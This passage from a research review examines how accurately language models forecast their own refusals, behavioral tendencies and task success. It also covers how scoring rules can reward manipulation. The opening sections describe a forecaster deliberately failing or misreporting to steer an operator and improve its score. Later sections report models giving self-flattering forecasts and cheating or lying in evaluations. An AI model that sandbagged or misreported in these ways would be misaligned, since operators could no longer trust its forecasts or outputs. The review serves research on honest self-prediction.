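Conditional forecasts also give the forecaster a new way to manipulate the outcome. Suppose a task can be done by two methods, with success chances of 50 and 25 percent, and the operator uses whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier loss of 0.25. If it instead forecasts 20 percent for the better method and 25 percent for the worse, the operator picks the worse one and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The false forecast goes undetected because the operator never tries the better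 method. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no ordinary scoring rule, including the Brier score, guarantees correct forecasts in every case of this kind.

Their most general solution is to stop charging the forecaster for unpredictability. If n runs under the same forecast q produce a fraction s of successes, the score is

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average this equals the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, without the p(1 − p) term. In the refusal example, forecasting 0 now has an expected loss of 0.04, and the correct forecast of 1/3 has an expected loss of 0. The coding agent with a 30 percent chance of success no longer gains by failing on purpose, since an honest attempt also has an expected loss of 0. Failing on purpose doesn't increase its loss either, so the developer still has to reward success separately.

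The method requires at least two independent runs under the same conditions. That is easy to arrange when a language model can receive the same request many times, but not when the task can happen only once. The score also covers only the option taken, so a forecaster can still lie about the others without penalty.

### Competing forecasters

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) removes the incentive to steer the operator's choice by scoring forecasters relative to one another. With two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the other's. If one persuades the operator to use a more predictable method, the outcome becomes easier for both to forecast, so the gain cancels.

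Suppose both forecasters give the better method a 20 percent chance of success when the true chance is 50 percent, and the operator believes the more favorable of the two forecasts for each method. Either forecaster can then improve its score by reporting 50 percent. The operator switches to the better method, and the honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.25 while the other expects 0.34, so the honest one gains 0.09 and its rival's score falls by the same amount. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the operator picks the best option and both forecasters are honest about it. Among scoring rules that don't favor particular outcomes in advance, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

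Hudson also ran simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately letting the training signal pass through the forecast's effect on the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions they steered the user toward but less accurate overall, and the user's benefit leveled off early. With competition, both overall accuracy and the user's benefit kept rising. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from one model also undid manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive for it.

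The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Hudson's simulations relaxed this assumption slightly, but an agent forecasting its own acts can break it. Suppose the coding agent competes against an outside forecaster who knows only that the agent usually succeeds 30 percent of the time. If the agent secretly decides to fail and forecasts 0, it has no loss and its rival has a loss of 0.09. The agent therefore again has an incentive to fail deliberately, until the rival learns to expect it. Using two outside forecasters would avoid the problem, but then the agent would no longer be forecasting its own behavior.

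## How well language models foresee their own choices and refusals

The incentives created by scoring matter only if a model can foresee its own behavior. The main experiments on this question use sealed forecasts. The model makes its forecast in one conversation and acts in another, so it doesn't see the forecast before acting. The experiments also don't reward the model for accuracy during the test, so it has no incentive to make itself more predictable.

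This design separates a model's ability to predict its behavior from the effect of its forecast on that behavior. But it measures only how often the act occurs when no forecast is visible, so the response function g remains unknown.

### Predicting refusals

Gondil's 300 requests cover ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, from safe educational questions to clearly harmful requests. Each request had three wordings, so every model made about 900 predictions.

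Accuracy depends both on how well a model distinguishes the requests it will refuse from those it will answer and on how readily it predicts refusal when the case is unclear. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, measures the two separately. Let H be the share of actual refusals that the model predicted (its hit rate), and F the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted refusal (its false-alarm rate). Then

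d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. The sensitivity d′ is zero if the predictions are unrelated to the behavior, and it rises as the model separates the two kinds of request better. The criterion c is negative if the model leans toward predicting refusal. Claude Sonnet 4's scores correspond to a hit rate of about 98.5 percent (z = 2.17) and a false-alarm rate of about 9 percent (z = −1.34), which give a d′ of 3.51 and a criterion of about −0.42.

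| Model | Accuracy | d′ | Criterion | ECE | Accuracy at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 0.017 | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 0.095 | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 0.216 | 76.3% |

By these figures, Llama distinguished requests it would refuse from those it would answer about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but it predicted refusal far too often. On requests that it nearly always answered, only 68.7 percent of its predictions were right. An operator who knew about this bias could correct for much of it. However, the published numbers for Llama are slightly inconsistent. Its d′ and criterion imply that it wrongly predicted refusal for about 22 percent of the requests it answered, while the 68.7 percent figure implies a rate closer to 30 percent.

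Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its top confidence rating to 85 percent of its predictions, and 98.3 percent of those were right, compared with about 80 percent of the rest. GPT-5.2 gave the top rating to 87 percent of its predictions, but also to 80 percent of its errors, so the rating did little to identify them. Llama's most confident predictions were less accurate than its others, about 94 percent of which were right. Gondil's proposal to have a human review low-confidence cases would therefore work well for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with Llama the human would mostly review correct predictions.

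All four models were much worse at predicting their own behavior on requests they sometimes refused. GPT-5.2's d′ fell from 1.78 on requests it almost always answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered. Each request had three wordings, and "usually answered" means the model refused one of them, so always predicting an answer would be right 67 percent of the time. Only the Claude models did better than that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 77.8 percent of these requests, GPT-5.2 on 66.0 percent and Llama on 55.6 percent.

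Gondil also found almost no requests with a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent, and concluded that models' behavior is rarely ambiguous. Three trials can't support this conclusion, because they can only produce rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. Even a request that a model refuses exactly half the time would fall outside the 40 to 60 percent range.

A forecaster could also reach this high overall accuracy from the harm labels alone, without knowing anything about the particular model. Gondil gives refusal rates of 0.3 percent for requests labeled borderline and 57 percent for those labeled "likely harmful", the second-highest level. If models answer everything milder than borderline and refuse everything at the highest level, a forecaster who predicted refusal for the top two levels would be right about 93 percent of the time. That matches Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and exceeds that of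 GPT-5.2 and Llama.

### Does a model know more about itself than others do?

A test of self-knowledge must compare the model with an outside observer who has the same behavioral data. The model has privileged access if it knows something about itself that the observer does not.

The current dispute over privileged access began with *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models to predict properties of replies they hadn't given. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its reply to a prompt, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. It had to answer without written reasoning. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and a second model on the same kind of data about the first, and tested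 both on new kinds of task.

| Model being predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being more capable. In a separate check, more data didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples.

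The training also improved a form of calibration. Binder and colleagues sampled 20 real replies and 20 answers to the hypothetical question for each prompt, and compared how often each result appeared. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should give "a" as the second letter in 70 percent of its hypothetical answers. On one such task, self-training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the second model's error was 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about these frequencies. However, the models never stated a probability. Their answers varied in roughly the right proportions over many samples, so a user who asked only once would not learn how likely each result was.

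In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict itself on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to change its behavior. This training included no questions about the model itself. Where its behavior had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent. A model that had only memorized facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behavior.

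Self-prediction training could also improve models' forecasts by making their behavior more predictable. Binder and colleagues checked for this by using prompts on which trained and untrained models varied about equally in their behavior, and the results held.

The models did not have this advantage on every task. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They could predict whether they would change an answer when a user questioned it, but other models could too. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted it with 76.5 percent accuracy.

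Naphade and colleagues looked for the same advantage without fine-tuning. In the four tasks of their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, models predict a particular word among the first ten of a reply, predict their choice in an ethical dilemma, work out which of several similar questions produced a reply, and write clues from which a fresh copy of themselves must guess a secret word. Across models and tasks, models did better on their own behavior than other models did on average (p = 0.021). Some of those other models may be poor predictors of any model, so their average is a weaker control than a second model trained to predict the first.

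The most interesting result concerns GPT-5.2 and the ethical dilemmas. The researchers compared the model's choices after reasoning with its forecasts of those choices and with its immediate answers to the dilemmas. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

which is zero when two distributions are identical. If a model picks one option 90 percent of the time after reasoning, a forecast of 80 percent has a divergence of 0.04, while an even split has a divergence of 0.37. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. It had evidently done more than report its first impulse. But the request for a forecast may simply have led it to consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues suggest something similar themselves, after finding that the forecasting prompt made a smaller model, Qwen3-32B,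 spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* tests self-prediction without asking for a forecast. A model sees a multiple-choice question that it answered earlier, but not its answer. It is told, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To reliably change its answer, it has to work out what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that the earlier answer had been lost. But some may have done so by choosing more randomly, and the evidence for self-prediction remained weak for all but one model.

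### What the advantage consists of

A model that predicts itself best may not be examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) discusses an objection by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict other models better when the two are more similar. Since a model is most similar to itself, it should predict itself best even without a special faculty for self-knowledge.

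Lindsey concludes from this work that models predict themselves better than other models can, because they have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, which shape both the forecast and the behavior. Lindsey also concludes that the experiments don't show that a model is aware of its own processing, and would call such forecasts "self-modeling" and reserve "introspection" for reports of current internal states. Lindsey's own experiments test introspection, which is a different ability from foreseeing a refusal. Lindsey inserts the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into a model's processing and tests whether the model notices. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20 percent of the time under the best conditions.

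In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) draw a related distinction between having privileged access to a computation and representing one's own states as one's own. Binder and colleagues had suggested that a model answers a hypothetical question about itself by self-simulation, in which it computes its reply internally and then reports the property the question asks about. Singh and colleagues accept that this would count as privileged access, since an outsider can't run the model's computation. But the model could do this without representing its states as its own. A model also uses its internal states to classify the sentiment of a review, and we don't conclude from this that it is observing them.

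For forecasting, it makes little difference whether self-simulation deserves the name introspection. What matters is how often it works, and the results conflict.

- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behavior helped outsiders predict it more than explanations written by models from other families, even stronger ones.
- Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behavior. The training helped even with prompts from an unfamiliar source, but the researchers don't claim that it worked through privileged access.
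- *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on whether sentences are grammatical, in which models' stated judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'.
- *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which models guessed their own sampling temperature no better than they guessed that of other models.

According to the survey, privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, and most of the positive results involve short replies or specially trained models.

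### Forecasting tendencies

A user deciding whether to trust a model usually wants to know how it tends to behave, such as how often it gives in to pressure. Blandfort and Pawar tested such tendencies with nine behavioral evaluations, including ones for demographic bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. They tested six smaller models, and three frontier models both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

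Each evaluation measures a rate under many conditions, such as how often a model gives in to pushback in each academic subject. The main score is the correlation r between predicted and measured rates. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates and 0 if the two are unrelated. Constant predictions are also scored as 0. Because r does not depend on whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, it measures something closer to resolution than to calibration.

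| Basis of the prediction | r |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| Description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The exact test items, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact items, other models' average answer about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' average measured behavior | 0.53 |

When asked directly, the models could barely tell the situations in which they would misbehave from those in which they wouldn't. Their predictions improved when they saw the exact test items, but were no less accurate when the question was about AI agents in general rather than themselves. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did.

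Models also didn't predict their own behavior better than another model did when both had records of that behavior. When a model saw its own measured rates on some conditions and predicted the rest, its predictions correlated with the measured rates at r = 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records and told which model they described, reached r = 0.28.

Measurement noise doesn't fully explain these low correlations. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest r a perfect predictor could reach given the limited number of trials, and the models' self-predictions typically reached about 27 percent of that ceiling, even when the models saw the items. A lack of differences between models doesn't explain the poor predictions either. Self-predictions were also poor on whether an agent breaks company policy, where about 97 percent of the reliable variation is specific to one model, compared with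 about 4 percent for which academic subjects are hard.

The self-predictions contained a little information that the average behavior of other models didn't. With that average held fixed, predictions based on the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with behavior. This could come from weak self-knowledge or from a better reading of the items.

Blandfort and Pawar could compare frontier and smaller models on four evaluations. When the models made predictions from the exact items, the correlation between predicted and actual behavior was 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest advantage for the frontier models. The frontier models' predictions matched the smaller models' behavior about as well as they matched the frontier models' own behavior.

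The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering forecast. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they could see the exact items. On the test of academic ability, where a high score is good, they rated themselves higher.

Describing the misconduct more explicitly could make a model deny more strongly that it would do it. One Gemini model predicted that it would cheat 75 percent of the time when asked about the situation vaguely, but zero percent when told that cheating meant choosing a wrong answer to gain points.

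Part of the trouble is that "would you" can ask for a statement of policy. In one comparison, 72 percent of answers to questions about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent for the same questions about a typical AI. "I would not" may be closer to a statement of intention than to a prediction. Yet this ambiguity doesn't seem to hide much self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found no relationship between how a model's answers about itself differed from its answers about a typical AI and how its behavior differed from that of other models.

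### One reply and a tendency

The models Gondil tested predicted most of their refusals correctly, while those Blandfort and Pawar tested could hardly describe their own tendencies. One reason is that a model can often predict refusals from general knowledge, since nearly any model will answer a harmless question and refuse a flagrantly harmful one. Another is that the researchers asked their models for different things.

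Binder and colleagues give the example of asking a model what the second letter of its reply would be if a prompt ended "Near the summits of Mount". As the model reads the prompt, it may already be computing the likely continuation, "Fuji", through the same computation that would produce the reply. It then needs only one more step to reach "u".

A language model can't work out in a single pass through its network how often it abandons correct answers in philosophy, because it would have to simulate many conversations, including the user's objections, and count the results. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that such a rate exists only implicitly in the weights, as the behavior those weights produce. A model could still learn the rate as a fact about itself, but it would have to learn each such rate separately.

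Their fine-tuning results support the distinction. Training Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of single replies raised its accuracy from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation for its self-reported rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A company that tests a model's self-knowledge with single prompts could therefore get an excellent result but learn almost nothing about whether to believe the model's description of its own character.

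Refusals are probably among the easier behaviors for a model to predict. A refusal is a property of a whole reply, but the opening words often reveal it, so a model may need to simulate only a short stretch of text. It can't take this shortcut when predicting its film reviews or stories.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest a way to test their account. If models can simulate single replies but can't combine them into an overall rate, asking about each test item separately and averaging the answers should predict that rate more accurately than showing all the items at once and asking for it directly. An operator could use the same method to get better forecasts.

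### Random variation

Some behavior is unpredictable even for a forecaster that knows everything about the model. If a model refuses a request a third of the time, no yes-or-no prediction can have an expected accuracy above two-thirds, and no forecast can have an expected Brier score below 0.22.

Random variation limits accuracy and resolution but doesn't prevent calibration. A model that forecasts "33 percent" for such requests is perfectly calibrated. Gondil's question allows only yes or no, so a model can express this uncertainty only through its confidence rating, which should be low in these cases. GPT-5.2's behavior varied with the wording on 75 requests, compared with 32 to 38 for the Claude models. This randomness explains its frequent errors, but it made most of them at top confidence, which randomness doesn't explain.

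### Choices that form during reasoning

Many models now write out long reasoning before they act. If that reasoning determines the action, a model forecasting its action beforehand has to predict the effect of reasoning it hasn't written yet.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced how an agent settles on a move as it reasons. The agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it immediately choose one of the four directions. The probability it assigned to its eventual move averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess, and 0.92 over the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

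The reasoning also helped cause the choice. When the researchers placed the beginning of the reasoning from one situation after the description of another, the agent gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the borrowed reasoning had originally led to, and at most 0.17 to the move it had made in the situation described. If the agent's probability for its eventual move was still below 0.7, adding one sentence in favor of its second choice switched its preference every time.

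A forecaster asked before the reasoning starts can't be both confident and accurate, but it can still be calibrated by assigning a 35 percent probability to a move that the agent makes 35 percent of the time.

These results come from one model in one simple world, and other work places the decision much earlier. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would call an external tool. In some cases the probe predicted this before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision reversed the behavior in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

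*Why2Speak* (2026) reports the reverse for models that must decide whether to act or abstain. It scores a probe by the chance that it ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three quarters of the reasoning, about the same as for a classifier given only the text, and reached 0.976 at the end.

A probe that predicts a model's answer doesn't always show that the model has decided. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), probes predicted the final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but were right 86 percent of the time one token before, because they were detecting the word about to appear. The study also found a model and task that didn't show this pattern. How early a choice forms evidently varies, and a model may forecast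 its tool use much better than it forecasts a long chain of moves.

### Information that models don't report

A model may also contain information about its future behavior that its stated forecasts don't use. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* trained probes on models' activations as they read a prompt, before they wrote any tokens, instead of asking the models for predictions. The probes predicted whether a model would fail to follow instructions or comply with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. A warning system built on the probes cut successful jailbreaks by 91 percent.

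A classifier that reads a model's activations can detect refusals much more accurately than the model itself reports them. *CT0* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model with an added component that classifies text from the model's internal state. Given a finished reply, this component identified whether it was a refusal with 96.5 percent accuracy. When asked to judge the reply it had just written, the model missed 48.9 percent of its refusals. Recognizing a refusal after the fact ought to be easier than forecasting one, so a poor stated forecast doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information.

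Researchers train probes on hundreds or thousands of labeled outcomes, an advantage that models lack. Probes are outside forecasters with access to the model's activations. A fair test also has to compare them with a classifier given only the prompt. Singh and colleagues reexamined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better.

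Information in the activations may also have little effect on the behavior. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, a probe could estimate how firmly the agent had settled on a move, but pushing the activations toward a given move produced it in only 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. In three cases, the agent correctly reported in a separate query that a wall blocked its way, then walked into it.

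## How well language models foresee their own success at tasks

An agent forecasting its own success has to judge how hard the task is as well as what it will do, often before it has seen the hard part. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates a task's feasibility, which depends on the task and the environment, from realized success, which also depends on the agent. If an agent thinks a task is 80 percent likely to be feasible and expects to complete 75 percent of feasible tasks like it, it should forecast a 60 percent chance of success (0.8 × 0.75).

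An agent's chance of success depends on more than its model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold, and ran every combination of instructions, reasoning settings, time limit and model size five times. In 42 percent of the combinations, some runs finished and others didn't. In the main experiments, the information given to the agent mattered more than the time limit or model size. A model's forecast of its own success should therefore account for the help and time it will get.

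A forecast can also change the result if the agent sees it. An agent that expects to fail may work harder, choose a safer method, give up early or decline the task, so the response function g could slope up or down. Some of the experiments below avoid this by asking for the forecast in a separate conversation. In others, the agent doing the task makes the forecast and can read it as it continues.

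### Before, during and after the work

The simplest test uses tasks that a model completes in one reply. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python problems, and separately had them write the code. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a problem before forecasting its success. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. More capable models weren't generally better forecasters, although overconfidence shrank across successive Claude models.

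Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model did the task and another estimated the chance of success. When estimating before the work, the second copy could read the code but not run it, and when estimating afterwards, it also saw the finished patch. In another version, the researchers told it to search the patch for bugs before estimating.

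The table also gives the AUROC, the chance that a random success received a higher estimate than a random failure (0.5 for guessing).

| Model (actual success rate) | Estimate made | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex (35%) | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After it | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After a bug search | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
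| | After it | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After a bug search | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | After it | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After a bug search | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

Of these three methods, the bug search gave the best calibration for every model, but the calibration was still poor. Its Brier scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. Predicting each model's overall success rate for every task would have given better scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

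In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a patch that added a missing field to a list an 85 percent chance of success. The bug-searching reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out of its output and said 25 percent, and the patch failed. But the bug search lowered GPT's estimates about as much on successes (11 points) as on failures (12), so it didn't make GPT better at telling them apart. Recalibrating GPT's ordinary reviews with a standard statistical formula reduced the ECE to 0.01, far lower than the bug search did. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failures than on successes, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

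Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models tell good work from bad. All three models' advance estimates ranked the tasks slightly better than their ordinary reviews did. The difference isn't statistically significant for any single model, but the suggested explanation is believable: a reviewer reassured by a reasonable-looking patch thinks less about what made the task difficult.

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each run. Claude's average fell from 58 to 17 percent and GPT's from 67 to 47. Each model's average fell by nearly the same amount in runs that later succeeded as in runs that later failed. At some checkpoints the ECE was only 0.19, lower than after a bug search. This is little evidence that the estimates were good, because the ECE was low only where the falling estimates came close to the true success rate.

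Barkan and colleagues found the opposite drift when the agent doing the task made the estimates. They gave models 499 software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked for a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so they first got better at telling the two apart, then became worse at it than when they started. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. The models that reasoned before acting forecast no better than the others.

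Each of these forecasts stayed in the conversation, where the agent could see it while working. The researchers also told the agent that they were judging its estimates and not its success, though they asked it to try its best. In principle, an agent could do well under this setup by predicting failure and then failing on purpose. The models' persistent overconfidence suggests that they didn't do this.

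On long research tasks, confidence becomes informative very late. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. The AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the last step. One reason is that the agents kept changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, 87 percent of runs contained at least one clear change of approach, and the average was 8.5. A confidence of 65 percent in a line of search is a poor predictor of the result if the agent abandons that line two steps later. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last change of direction and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it.

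The last-step figure is far better than the one for reviews of finished software patches, which hardly beat guessing. This may be because an agent can check a candidate answer against each clue in the question, while a patch can look right and still fail tests the reviewer never sees.

### Training an agent to forecast at every step

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to attach a forecast to each action. The target for the forecast cₜ at step t is

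cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ),

where hₜ is everything that has happened so far and Y is 1 if the whole attempt eventually succeeds. An action can be sensible and still belong to a doomed attempt, so the training scored the forecast against the final outcome and not against the quality of the step. Each forecast earned 1 − (cₜ − Y)², a calibration reward of the Brier type, alongside a separate reward for success.

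A forecast can rank steps well for reasons that have nothing to do with how the attempt is going. The task may be easy. The attempt may also have gone on for a long time, which is a bad sign in itself when successful attempts tend to be short. Hathidara separates these by changing which steps the AUROC compares:

- Comparing all steps mixes every influence together.
- Comparing each task's average forecast shows only whether the agent knows which tasks are hard.
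- Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes difficulty.
- Comparing them at the same step number also removes depth, meaning how far the attempt has gone.

In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a control rule that used only the step number predicted success as well as or better than every trained agent when all steps were counted. Over the first three steps, the rule did no better than guessing.

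Training cut the ECE in ALFWorld from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the exact reward. Much of that gain came from lower forecasts, which fell on average from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. About 20 percent of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts contributed far more steps, so only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts. The Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. A constant forecast of 5.7 percent would have scored 0.054, so by this measure the trained agents' forecasts were little better than always predicting the base rate.

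Training improved the forecasts made at early steps. Over the first three steps, it raised the AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10 percent of those steps with the highest forecasts, the share that led to success rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent. When made to give its most likely answer, the untrained model forecast exactly 50 percent at the first step of each of 64 tasks. After training, the agent's first forecast distinguished tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

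The agent had learned which tasks it fails. It did not get reliably better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task (AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after). In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, this ability did improve in the first few steps. An operator could use the ALFWorld agent's forecasts to decide which chores to hand to a person, but not which of several attempts at one chore to stop.

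### Tasks that need several skills

Success at a task with two parts usually requires getting both right. If a model is correct 80 percent of the time at arithmetic and 80 percent of the time at logic, and its errors are independent, it would succeed 64 percent of the time at a task that needs both. A forecast of 80 percent for that task would be 16 points too high.

Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, tested forecasts of this kind on 16 models from eight laboratories. The main version had 112 tasks covering all 28 pairs of eight domains, among them arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding. In a fresh conversation, each model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was of answering a combined task correctly. Wang then computed a "compositional calibration error":

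(1/n) Σ (|p_both − a_both| − |p_one − a_one|).

Here p is the forecast and a is the accuracy. The first p and a are for the combined task, the second are for its primary domain alone, and the sum runs over the n combined tasks. Suppose a model forecasts 90 percent on combined tasks and gets 30 percent right, a gap of 60 points. If its gap in the primary domain alone is 10 points, its compositional error is 0.50. A score of zero means only that combining domains made the model's forecasts no worse, so a model with that score can still be miscalibrated, unlike one with an ECE of zero.

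The scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.758, compared with 0.500 to 0.943 in an earlier version with about 25 tasks and 15 models. Wang concludes that models can't predict their performance on such tasks at all.

That claim is probably too strong, because the formula measures the size of the error on each task separately. If a model tries each combined task once, its accuracy on that task is either 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated forecast of 50 percent is off by 50 points every time. Some of the compositional error may therefore come from ordinary uncertainty. The averages are better evidence of overconfidence, since every model's mean confidence was above 73 percent and its accuracy was below 54 percent, a gap of at least 19 points. Most of the models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are now well behind the frontier.

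### Learning from earlier attempts

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models become more cautious about taking on a kind of task after repeatedly failing at it within one conversation. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It could see its earlier forecasts, decisions, solutions and results, along with a reminder to learn from past failures.

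The researchers chose the tasks so that exactly half were solvable. For most models, they drew on 271 problems that all of those models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would earn nothing on average, and a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract, with an average forecast above 50 percent. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat and its acceptance rate sharply, to about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, even though it had become no better at predicting which tasks it could do.

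That is possible because the model already had some ability to rank tasks but wasn't using it. Suppose it now declines the half it rates lowest and can complete 65 percent of the rest. It then earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per contract offered, without ranking tasks any better than before. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also gained mostly by declining more.

Wang's results on feedback are more discouraging. For most of the 15 models tested, feedback in one domain barely changed how much they later bet on their answers in that domain, compared with answers in an unrelated domain.

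Explicit records of past attempts work better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, stored each of a model's graded attempts with the confidence it had stated. For a new task, their system finds the 50 most similar attempts made with similar confidence and calculates how often they succeeded. If the model stated 90 percent confidence but only 60 percent of those attempts succeeded, the system shows it that record, and the model states its confidence again. The final estimate averages this new figure with the past success rate. Across nine benchmarks, including three with interactive agents, this method had the lowest average calibration error of those compared. Using another model's record usually worked nearly as well, except where the two models made different mistakes. However, the method estimates whether work the model has already done is successful,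 so it may help less before the work begins.

### The newest models

Two studies from late 2026 cover more recent models. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models written descriptions of command-line tasks and asked them to forecast their success before taking any action. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Two small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. All three lowered their forecasts on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

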